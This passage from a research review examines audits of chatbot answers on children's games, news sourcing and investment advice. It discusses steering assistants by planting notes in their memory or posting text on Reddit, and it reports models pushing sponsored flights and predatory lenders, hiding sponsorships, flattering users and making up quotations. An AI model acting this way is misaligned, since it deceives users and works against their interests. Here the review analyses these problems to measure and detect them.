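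The precision column is the most relevant to biased answers, since an incomplete answer loses marks there. But VoiceBox did not publish a list of the facts a good answer about each game had to include, so readers can't use its scores to work out how often a chatbot failed to mention loot boxes or strangers.

#### The mistakes and where they came from

Chatbots often mixed up different versions of a game. ChatGPT gave an eight-step guide to buying "Leaf Tickets" in Animal Crossing: New Horizons on the Nintendo Switch, although these exist only in a separate mobile game. Chatbots also had trouble separating a game from what other people had built around it. When rating how "pay-to-win" Minecraft is (how far players can buy an advantage), Claude gave the official shop 1 out of 10 but the game 8 overall, because independent servers sell ranks and loot-box keys. For Roblox, most chatbots gave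 a pay-to-win score of 3 or 4, but Grok gave 8.

The higher scores may not be wrong. Minecraft's maker prohibits pay-to-win sales on servers, but a child on a server that ignores the rule will still encounter them. VoiceBox acknowledges that including these outside risks may give parents a more realistic picture. Gemini's answer on Roblox was probably the most useful because it scored each type of purchase separately, giving 9 to passes sold within games and 1 to clothing and other items for a player's character.

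Most of the factual errors VoiceBox describes made a game look riskier than it was. Meta AI presented a social media rumour about a black market in Marvel Rivals as fact, and warned of a security flaw that the developers had fixed months earlier. A few errors were too reassuring, such as Meta AI's suggestion that Animal Crossing wouldn't "break the bank". VoiceBox picked these examples to illustrate problems and did not count them, but they show no sign that ordinary assistants favour publishers.

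Many errors came from Reddit, X and Instagram, which the chatbots used when official sources had gaps. Player discussions can reveal risks that official guides don't cover yet, such as gambling sites that accept Counter-Strike items. But they are also the easiest place for an outsider to plant text, as the Cornell researchers showed with Reddit comments. VoiceBox recommends that expert organisations publish more material for parents. That may well be good advice, but Parent Zone commissioned the audit and benefits from the recommendation. VoiceBox also found that chatbots cited Parent Zone especially often. The prompts may have led them to its pages by using the phrase "financial harm", which Parent Zone uses in its own work.

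### How the wording changed the answer

VoiceBox concluded that the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of chatbot. "Is it safe?" produced the weakest answers, which were broad and usually dealt with violence, bad language or contact with other players, not money. The parent in Microsoft's scenario asks this kind of question, so even an assistant that nobody had tampered with might not have mentioned the game's predatory monetisation.

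Questions that mentioned financial harm and the child's age got better answers. Even then, the chatbots usually failed to point out that a child was younger than the game's recommended age. Gemini and ChatGPT were the most likely to mention it.

VoiceBox got the most useful information from detailed requests, and Parent Zone's *Trusting chatbots* includes three that parents can copy. One is for a table of purchases with scores, one is for the tactics a game uses to encourage spending, and one is for the parental controls on spending. None covers strangers, so a parent who used only these prompts would learn about chat only if the chatbot mentioned it without being asked. The table prompt also limits the answer to the table, prices and a short summary.

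Detailed prompts can also lead chatbots to make things up. ChatGPT wrote its Leaf Tickets guide when asked for the steps "a user would have to go through" to buy something, which implied that there was something to buy. Gemini wrongly claimed that Minecraft itself has daily login and streak rewards. VoiceBox doesn't say which prompt produced that answer, but in one of its detailed prompts it asked for tactics "such as time-limited offers, streak rewards, or peer pressure incentives". It would be safer to ask first whether the game uses any such tactics.

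### Why four chatbots recommended 18+ for EA Sports FC

Four of the five chatbots recommended an 18+ rating for EA Sports FC 25, which PEGI had rated 3. Parent Zone took this as a sign that chatbots can identify risks that traditional ratings miss, and VoiceBox suggested using chatbots as a second opinion.

Comparing the chatbots' age ratings with PEGI's 3 is less fair than it looks, because VoiceBox's prompt asked them for "a suggested age rating based on potential financial risk", whereas PEGI judged the content. The chatbots also disagreed with one another when the risk was less clear. For Clash of Clans, Grok suggested 13+ and Gemini 16+, partly because some models gave parental controls much more weight than others.

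Still, PEGI has since moved in the same direction. Games with paid random items now get at least a 16, and games with completely unrestricted chat get an 18, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). In October PEGI began applying the rule on random items to existing digital-only games, including Pokémon Go, which VoiceBox had used in its audit as an example of a game with a low rating and hidden costs. But Kicevski (2026), in *EA Sports FC 27 Gets PEGI 16*, notes that FC 25 is still PEGI 3, even though PEGI lists paid random items among its features. For that game, a parent who asks a chatbot about financial risk may still learn more than one who reads only the age on the box.

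### ChatGPT's advice on screen use

In *Investigating the Quality of Chat Generative Pretrained Transformer's (ChatGPT) Parenting Advice*, Munzer, Jordan and colleagues (2026) used the kind of checklist that would have made VoiceBox's scores easier to interpret. They wrote 100 questions based on a national poll of parents' most pressing concerns, which included screen media, mental health, feeding and vaping. Several coders marked 15 items as present or absent in each answer, and seven of those items made up a quality score from 0 to 7.

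Advice on screen media averaged 3.7, compared with 4.6 for mental health and 5.0 for smoking and vaping. The answers were accurate overall. They often explained the benefits of a parenting approach but rarely explained its risks or how a child's development or the family's circumstances might change the advice.

Munzer and colleagues collected the answers from ChatGPT 4o in June and July 2024, two years before they published, so their scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. Their study also covers screen media, a much wider subject than games. Their method would work well for games, though. A checklist for Roblox could include random purchases, chat settings, age checks and spending limits, and graders could count how many answers mention each one.

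### Steered assistants and parents' decisions

Both studies tested ordinary assistants that no one had steered. VoiceBox also used new chats with no history, so its audit was a poor test for memory poisoning. Parent Zone nevertheless tells parents that the most effective chatbot may be the one they use most regularly. An assistant that has stored the child's age and habits could give more relevant advice, but it has also had more opportunities to save a planted note. VoiceBox did not test either possibility.

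Researchers could test for steering without much difficulty. They could save a note in an assistant's memory praising a publisher, ask many times about one of the publisher's games, and compare the answers with those from an identical assistant without the note. If 60% of answers did not mention loot boxes with the note and 55% did not without it, the note would account for only 5 percentage points.

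Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which parents received a biased answer about a game and then made a decision. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues (2024) concluded that parents will trust and rely on information from ChatGPT, but they studied children's healthcare. An experiment on games wouldn't have to put a child at risk. Parents could read either a full answer or one that omits chat and spending, then set up a practice account for an imaginary eight-year-old. Researchers could compare the chat settings and spending limits the parents chose.

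## Audits of news answers: accuracy and choice of sources

A chatbot's answer about the news can get the story wrong, credit it to the wrong outlet or to none, or draw on too few outlets. In Microsoft's news scenario, every headline could be true and correctly credited, but the overview would still be lopsided because one outlet supplied all of it.

### What 22 public broadcasters found

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots report news accurately and credit their sources comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in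 the Myanmar earthquake?" Some broadcasters also asked about their own countries, which brought the total to about 3,000 answers, but the main figures cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

Journalists graded the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added judgements that the cited source didn't contain. For each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

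| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four chatbots made serious factual errors about equally often, in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini came last because of how it credited its sources. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

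According to the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), this happens 45% of the time. But that figure includes answers that have correct facts and no link. The 20% figure is a more useful measure of how often an assistant gets the news badly wrong, and it is still high.

Many of the factual errors were outdated claims. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each identified him as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Other answers had sourcing errors. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as factual reporting and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Perplexity made up two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham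 and attributed them to the union and the city council.

The context grade is this study's closest measure of biased answers, because it covers facts and perspectives that an answer left out. But it doesn't record which side an omission favoured, so the 14% could include omissions that favour different sides.

#### How far to trust the broadcasters' grades

The broadcasters had an interest in finding faults, because they were grading products that compete with them for audiences. In their report, they complain that assistants divert readers from trusted outlets, and they ask regulators to consider making public broadcasters' content easier to find. This conflict of interest matters more for judgements about tone or context than for facts anyone can check, such as the name of the pope.

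The wording of the questions is a bigger problem for the sourcing figure. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", naming the broadcaster that asked it. This gave the journalists sources they knew well, but it also gave the assistants an extra instruction that they could fail to follow. Gemini, for example, told the Dutch broadcaster NOS to look for articles on NOS's own website. Few ordinary users ask for news this way, so the 31% may be too high for everyday questions. Because of the request, the study also can't be used to tell which outlets the assistants would have picked for themselves.

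Assistants seem to have improved since an earlier BBC round in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker. Serious factual problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement on that measure. However, the first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which may hide some progress.

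The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a 2026 round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered an EBU event in July, still gave the 2025 figures.

### Newer tests of accuracy

The best 2026 evidence on accuracy is considerably more favourable. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC articles in six languages and put them to six models with web search, mostly within a day of publication. Four of the models got more than 90% right, from 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet up to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. (Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over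 Grok 4, which scored 95.0%, means little.)

In a one-day check, the researchers removed the five answer options, which people don't usually give a chatbot, and average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. The models got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. One Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, but the models answered from English-language sources, which gave 10% to 12%.

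That error was typical. In 71.5% of the wrong answers, the model had either failed to find a relevant source or found one that covered the same subject with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3.3%, so the models had much more trouble finding the right article than reading it.

The chatbots were also easy to mislead. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, as a user with a poor memory might, models that had scored 88% to 96% dropped to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

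Chatbots may do better with well-known falsehoods. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked such stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot can probably find plenty of corrections of a widely debunked story, whereas nobody publishes a correction of one user's mistake. Corrections don't always help, however. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models both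 before and after it had written about the false claims.

### Missing credit

An accurate answer may not tell the reader whose reporting it came from. Without that information, a reader can't notice that the last ten answers all relied on the same newspaper. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged them all bad at citing news. The most detailed figures since then come from Canada.

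In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked eight models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off, so the models could rely only on their training. For stories from before the end of that training, the models showed at least some knowledge in 74% of answers. Of those answers, 92% credited no source, not even one as vague as "Canadian media".

The 92% figure is a little unfair as a test of the models, because a model without web search generally has no record of which article a fact came from. Any outlet it named might be a guess. Bridgman and Owen's second test is closer to what users see. They turned on search and asked cheaper models from the same four companies about the subjects of 140 recent articles, using everyday questions such as what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news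 site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

The models named the outlet that had published the chosen article in at most 16% of answers. Some of those omissions are legitimate, because the model drew on another outlet's version of the story. But readers can still credit the wrong newsroom. In a small check of the consumer products, Claude found facts from the Toronto Star's reporting on a cancelled condo project and credited them to Toronto Life, a free publication that had also covered it.

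Bridgman and Owen call the missing names a design choice, because naming rose to between 74% and 97% when they asked for sources. But those questions also named the outlet, so the models only had to repeat the name. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could identify an outlet unaided, although companies could certainly display the names of the sites their search tools retrieve.

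The Canadian data also suggest some concentration in the choice of sources. With search off, models named an outlet as their source 761 times, and 238 of those mentions (31%) were of CBC News, the public broadcaster. Grok produced 95% of all such mentions, so this result mostly describes one company's models.

### Which outlets chatbots choose

The clearest evidence on how heavily AI tools rely on a few sources comes from a small British study by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank. In October and November 2025, its researchers put 100 AI-generated news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, then analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. On average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand.

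IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the BBC in none. The BBC was also missing from Gemini's answers, but Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5% of questions and Perplexity for 36%. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to AI Overviews would therefore get a very different selection of British journalism, probably without realising it.

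These figures make the answers' sources look less varied than they were. Journalism made up only 40% of the tools' sources, and government websites supplied another 23%. A brand with 34% of the journalism would have had about 14% of all the sources. AI Overviews also appeared for only 61 of the 100 questions, and IPPR calls the experiment small-scale. The think tank campaigns for AI companies to pay publishers and for a public-interest AI news service led by the BBC, so the BBC's absence suits its argument. But counting links involves much less judgment than the broadcasters' grading did.

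#### Why the Guardian and not the BBC

This could have happened without anyone steering ChatGPT. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, and the BBC blocks AI companies from collecting its pages. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* said the company respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. Perplexity cited the BBC despite the block. It says it respects such blocks but works with outside companies that also collect pages.

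The OpenAI deal can't fully explain the Guardian's prominence, because the Guardian was also Gemini's most-cited news source. It is unclear whether payment makes an outlet more prominent, and IPPR asked for more openness about this. If it does, users would be getting news with a commercial bias they could hardly detect.

Suzgun and colleagues found the same gap in February 2026. All their questions came from BBC articles, yet GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%. GPT-5 still answered 85% of the questions correctly by finding the facts elsewhere. So excluding a major outlet may barely reduce accuracy on simple facts. It could matter more for questions about which stories are important or how to interpret them. Outlets differ on those questions, and a multiple-choice test can't grade the answers.

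Citing many sources doesn't guarantee good ones either. In the same study, GPT-4o mini's Arabic answers often cited the Arabic service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported a similar finding in September from Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation.

#### Measuring concentration

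Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one outlet's percentage share of the citations. If one outlet had all of them, the index would be 100², or 10,000. A hundred outlets with 1% each would give 100. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so an outlet with 34% adds 34², or 1,156 points, while one with 1% adds 1.

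The shares for each tool in Tobitt (2026), *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, show how much the leading brand alone contributes:

| Tool | Most-cited news brand | Share of news citations | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 1,681 |
| Gemini | Guardian | 37% | 1,369 |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 961 |
| ChatGPT | Guardian | 27% | 729 |

The index also depends on the other outlets' shares. If one outlet had 34% and another 66 had 1% each, the index would be 1,222. If a second outlet had 30% and the remaining 36% were split equally among 36 others, it would be 2,092. A common threshold for a highly concentrated market is 2,000.

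In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen calculated the index for all four tools from the shares of their ten most-cited brands and compared the results with figures for how people in the UK reached online news in 2017. The AI tools were far more concentrated than search engines, news aggregators or social media. They were also more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, the most concentrated route in 2017.

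Nielsen cautions that the comparison relies on two different kinds of data. Most of the 2017 data came from software that tracked what people read, whereas the AI figures come from answers to questions that an AI model generated. A person who mostly asks about football might see quite different outlets from those in IPPR's sample. The web also changed between 2017 and 2025, so some of the difference may not be due to AI. A fair test would put the same questions to a chatbot and a search engine on the same day.

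Earlier audits consistently found that search engines' news results were also concentrated on a few popular outlets, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025). The change from search engines to chatbots is therefore probably one of degree, and Nielsen's figures are the best available estimate of its size.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026) used a different measure, the Gini index, which is 0 when every cited site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 when one site gets nearly all of them. It collected 2,848 answers on politics, health and the environment from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and reported a Gini index of 0.68. This confirms that citations are unequal, but it isn't comparable with Nielsen's figures. For example, two outlets with half the citations each would score 0 on the Gini index but 5,000 on the HHI.

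### Browser summaries were mostly faithful

Chatbots look much better when the reader has already chosen the article. Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet can all summarise the open page. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had all three summarise 13,777 political articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries. The articles came from 15 American outlets, divided equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning.

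An AI model then split the summaries into sentences and checked each one against the article. On average the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. It neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%, many of which used loose wording or added background that tended to be true. Human checkers agreed with 94% of the model's labels in a sample of 880 sentences. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%) and Chrome's had the lowest (76.6%).

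Much of the apparent gap between the 2.5% contradiction rate and the broadcasters' 20% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole answers. The summaries in the human-checked sample averaged about ten sentences. If errors fell at random, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of containing at least one contradiction. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster. Many of the contradictions were also minor, such as a plural in place of a singular.

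The summaries were also less politically slanted than the articles. Most kept the original slant, but 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary, and 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

However, the reduction was uneven. Summaries toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticised them. For Democrats, the two rates were nearly equal. Summarising can therefore make a balanced set of articles unbalanced without anyone intending it. Given 100 articles favourable to Republicans and 100 critical of them, a reader of the summaries would see about 59 favourable and 77 critical. Xia and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences in how articles express support and criticism.

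Checking sentence by sentence also can't catch omissions, so a summary that left out the government's reply to an accusation could still score 100%. The ratings of slant might catch some omissions because they apply to the whole text, but they were less reliable, matching human judgement 80% of the time.

#### Why both sets of results can be true

A browser's summary function starts with an article, while a chatbot asked about the news must first choose what to search for, which results to open and which to rely on. Xia and colleagues give this as the reason their results are better than the broadcasters'. The errors that Suzgun and colleagues found support this explanation, since the models rarely misread a correct source but often failed to find one. Some of the difference may also be progress, because the browser study tested products from early 2026 and the broadcasters tested products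 from mid-2025.

The browser results do not show that assistants choose outlets well, because the reader chose them. In Microsoft's scenario, an assistant could summarise ten articles from one outlet faithfully, and even soften their tone, but the reader would still get only that outlet's account of the day's news.

### Why steering towards a leading outlet would be hard to notice

Suppose somebody plants a note in ChatGPT's memory telling it to prefer the Guardian, and the user then sees the Guardian in at least four of the next five news answers. At the 58% rate that IPPR found, this would happen about 30% of the time without the note, if each answer were independent. For GB News, at 3%, the chance would be about four in a million. A user would therefore have good reason to check the assistant's saved memories after repeatedly seeing GB News, but not after repeatedly seeing the Guardian.

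An auditor with thousands of links could detect a smaller change, but would still have to rule out innocent causes. A new licensing deal or a publisher's decision to block an AI company could shift citations as much as a planted note. IPPR warns that the sources AI tools cite "can change overnight". Models may also favour an outlet's name because of their training, as Khan and colleagues found when they swapped the names on articles.

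These audits would have missed a note planted in a chatbot's memory, as would VoiceBox's audit of advice about games. IPPR turned off all personalisation, and Bridgman and Owen started a new conversation for every question in their main test with web search. Both decisions make sense for measuring what a typical user gets, but a planted note affects only one user's answers.

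## Tests of ordinary investment advice from chatbots

Investment advice from a chatbot that nobody has steered is easier to grade than an answer about a game or the news, because researchers can compare a portfolio's numbers with those of a cheap index fund or an economic model.

### How an answer can understate risk

An answer understates risk when it leaves out or plays down something that could cost the investor money. Examples include wide price swings, fees that reduce the return every year, having everything in one asset, and needing the cash before a fallen price recovers.

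Suppose a business has $200,000 in reserves and spends $40,000 a month. Its owner asks about investing the reserves in a cryptocurrency that halved in price two years ago and doubled last year. Two answers could repeat all these facts. The first warns that prices are volatile and suggests buying in stages. The second points out that if the price halved again, the reserves would cover two and a half months of costs instead of five, and the owner might have to sell at the bottom to pay staff. Both answers are true and contain a warning, but only the second mentions the risk that could close the business.

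A disclaimer is a poor test of whether a chatbot's investment advice is sound. *Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, found disclaimers in about 95% of chatbots' recommendations, including many for portfolios that the researchers considered too risky.

### What chatbots put in a portfolio

Winder and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They varied the investor's age (15, 30 or 50) and willingness to take risks, and collected 270 answers. They compared the suggested portfolios with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from around the world. American companies made up over 93% of the chatbots' share holdings, compared with 59% of the fund's. More than half of the money went into individual companies or funds whose managers pick shares, and the portfolios had higher fees than the Vanguard fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar biases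 in a later check.

Over the next 18 months, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios performed about as well as the fund after adjusting for volatility. Winder and colleagues attributed this to a boom in technology shares, which the chatbots favoured. The fund is also an imperfect benchmark because it holds only shares, and a cautious 50-year-old might want bonds as well.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 models to suggest portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk preferences, home country, gender, experience and interest in sustainability. The portfolios generally suited the investor, and their past performance matched that of professionally managed ones. But some of the results were consistent with home bias, the familiar human mistake of putting too much money into one's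 own country.

The most realistic test is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), because ordinary people wrote the questions. About 1,000 American adults described their finances and asked for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 until death. For each simulated year, they picked a question from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and inserted the simulated person's figures. They converted the model's answer into amounts to spend, save and invest, then applied random changes in income and markets.

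GPT-5.2's advice was mostly sensible. It would have led more than 99% of the simulated people to invest in the stock market at some point, mainly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the real respondents owned no shares. People who held individual shares or assets such as gold and cryptocurrency had only small amounts, averaging 2–3% of their wealth. The need for accessible cash came up in 83% of the model's answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. When the advice was wrong, it tended to be too cautious. For example, people who followed it cut their spending by about half after losing a job, even when they had plenty of savings.

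These results look much better than Winder and colleagues' partly because the models are newer. The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. Winder and colleagues asked for a table with each investment's ticker symbol, which could have encouraged the chatbots to name individual companies.

If an assistant told the business owner to put everything into cryptocurrency, that would be very different from GPT-5.2's usual advice. The difference would be a good reason to look for a planted instruction, although none of these studies asked about a company's reserves. A recommendation to put 5% into a particular coin would stand out much less.

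### Advice that follows what investors say about themselves

A sensible portfolio for the average person can be wrong for a particular one. Financial advisers distinguish a client's willingness to take risks from their capacity to bear losses, which depends on income, savings and how soon they will need the money. The business owner, for example, might be very willing to take risks but need the money to pay wages that week.

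Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models consider both. They invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes, savings and debts varied almost independently, and asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products. They trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

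| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance in the share given to stocks | Most influential detail for cash and savings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | Risk tolerance (82.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | Risk tolerance (36.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | Risk tolerance (22.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | Liquid assets (29.8%) |

Ross and Lo summarised these weights with the same index that Nielsen used for news outlets, but on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, and risk tolerance alone accounts for nearly all of that (0.882² ≈ 0.778). So GPT-4o would probably have recommended similar amounts of stock to two clients who both called themselves aggressive, even if one had far less money to fall back on. GPT-5.4's recommendations depended on more factors, especially for how much to keep in cash.

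Requiring the models to search the web made the portfolios more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more similar across clients.

Fieberg and colleagues considered it a strength that the models adjusted their advice to clients' risk preferences. Ross and Lo object that people misjudge their own risk tolerance, especially by overestimating it when markets are rising, and that willingness to take risks is only half of what an adviser has to assess. Their objection is convincing for anyone who may need the money soon. However, Ross and Lo's method shows which details influence the advice and doesn't measure how many clients received a bad portfolio. They also acknowledge that reasonable advisers would disagree about the right portfolio.

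*One Advisor for the Whole World?* found a similar weakness by giving leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the recommendations barely differed between countries and depended mainly on the model. The models also did not account for the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

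Many people don't know what they want from their investments, or want things that conflict, such as high growth and no losses. Reviewing earlier research, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) notes that chatbots may recommend unsuitable investments in such cases. Ross and Lo's review adds that chatbots can be as good as human advisers at drawing out a client's preferences, but that their advice can fail when they get those preferences wrong. An assistant would probably help the business owner more by asking when the next large bill was due than by asking how willing they felt to take risks.

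### How much depends on the question

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran their simulation with questions from different groups, keeping the random changes in income and markets the same. Questions from people with low financial literacy led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than questions from people with high literacy, mostly because the model recommended fewer stocks. Questions from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less, or about $100,000, because the model recommended saving less. A portfolio with fewer stocks is also less risky, so less wealth doesn't always mean the advice was worse.

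Women's questions led to 4.1% less wealth than men's. To find out why, the researchers took questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About a third of the gap in recommended stocks came from the model treating the same question differently depending on the stated gender, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. Fieberg and colleagues had found no evidence of gender discrimination, but they tested older models on standardised profiles.

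The advice improved with a more detailed question, in which the researchers gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns and taxes, and asked for advice to a professional standard. The share of recommended savings rates that were round multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 15%, and people cut their spending less after losing a job.

Winder and colleagues added one sentence to the question, as an ordinary investor could. When they asked ChatGPT to avoid management fees, it still put more than 48% of the money in single companies or actively managed funds. Asking it to avoid common mistakes, including poor diversification and active management, worked better, though this helps only people who already know what those mistakes are. With that request, the American share fell to about 80%, and the portfolios no longer followed recent trends more than the benchmark did.

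### What happens when the model has a commercial incentive

None of these tests gave the models a sponsor. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test, most models favoured a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much, and some of the study's other results concern money more directly.

The models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a separate test, the user had only enough money for the cheaper flight, and the models still recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. To see what was influencing the models, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation:

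log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c − s)/w + γrs

The log-odds rise as the recommendation becomes more likely. The price of the cheaper flight is c, the price of the sponsored one is s, the user's wealth is w and the commission rate is r. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β measures how much it responds to the user's costs, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's costs, but they responded less consistently to the commission. An instruction to favour a sponsor may therefore be enough to bias the advice, however little the sponsor pays, although some models recommended the sponsored flight so often to begin with that a higher commission could do little to raise the rate.

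Telling models to protect the customer didn't always work either. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both usually recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. When models brought up a sponsored flight the user hadn't asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues tested a sponsored loan rather than sponsored investments, and GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test with a user in financial distress, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o each recommended the payday lender in all 100 trials. A business owner who had lost the company's reserves might well ask a chatbot where to borrow.

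### Chatbots that correct financial mistakes

Chatbots can also talk people out of bad ideas about money. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked Americans to rate ten statements about finance from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). All ten were common misconceptions, such as ones about predicting markets from past performance, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this. Each participant explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing, discussed it with GPT-4o and then rated it again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change the person's mind and given it finance professors' reasons why the statement was wrong.

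In the first of three experiments, 239 participants discussed both the misconception and a neutral statement with a chatbot. Their belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than their belief in the neutral statement, and the change was still present ten days later among those who came back.

The second experiment, with 721 participants, compared the correcting chatbot with one that discussed the misconception without trying to correct it. The correcting chatbot reduced belief by 49 points more than an unrelated task did, while the other chatbot made no measurable difference on average. However, belief rose by at least 5 points in 27.6% of the people who used the other chatbot, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. When the researchers asked GPT-4o several times whether it agreed with the misconceptions, its answers were inconsistent, and it sometimes agreed.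 In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports that Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

The 49-point figure may be too high. The researchers excluded people who had sent too few relevant messages, but only from the group that used the correcting chatbot. They kept 76% of that group and 99% of the group that used the other chatbot. Only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns, so the longer discussion may also explain some of the difference. Participants also reported beliefs rather than investing money, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

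In the third experiment, arguments pitched well below a person's financial knowledge shifted belief by 29 points less than arguments at the right level, and participants found them less convincing.

The correcting chatbot was much like a steered assistant, because it was told to persuade and its users didn't know that the researchers considered their belief mistaken. In this case, it pushed them towards what finance professors think is true. Greubel and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot promoted either the better or the worse of two funds, shows that the same kind of persuasion can also lead people to a worse investment.

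### What the British regulator warns

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services in the UK. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, it warns investors that AI cannot predict how an investment will perform. The FCA also says it does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, which "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". A tool that a company offers specifically for financial advice would probably fall under its rules.

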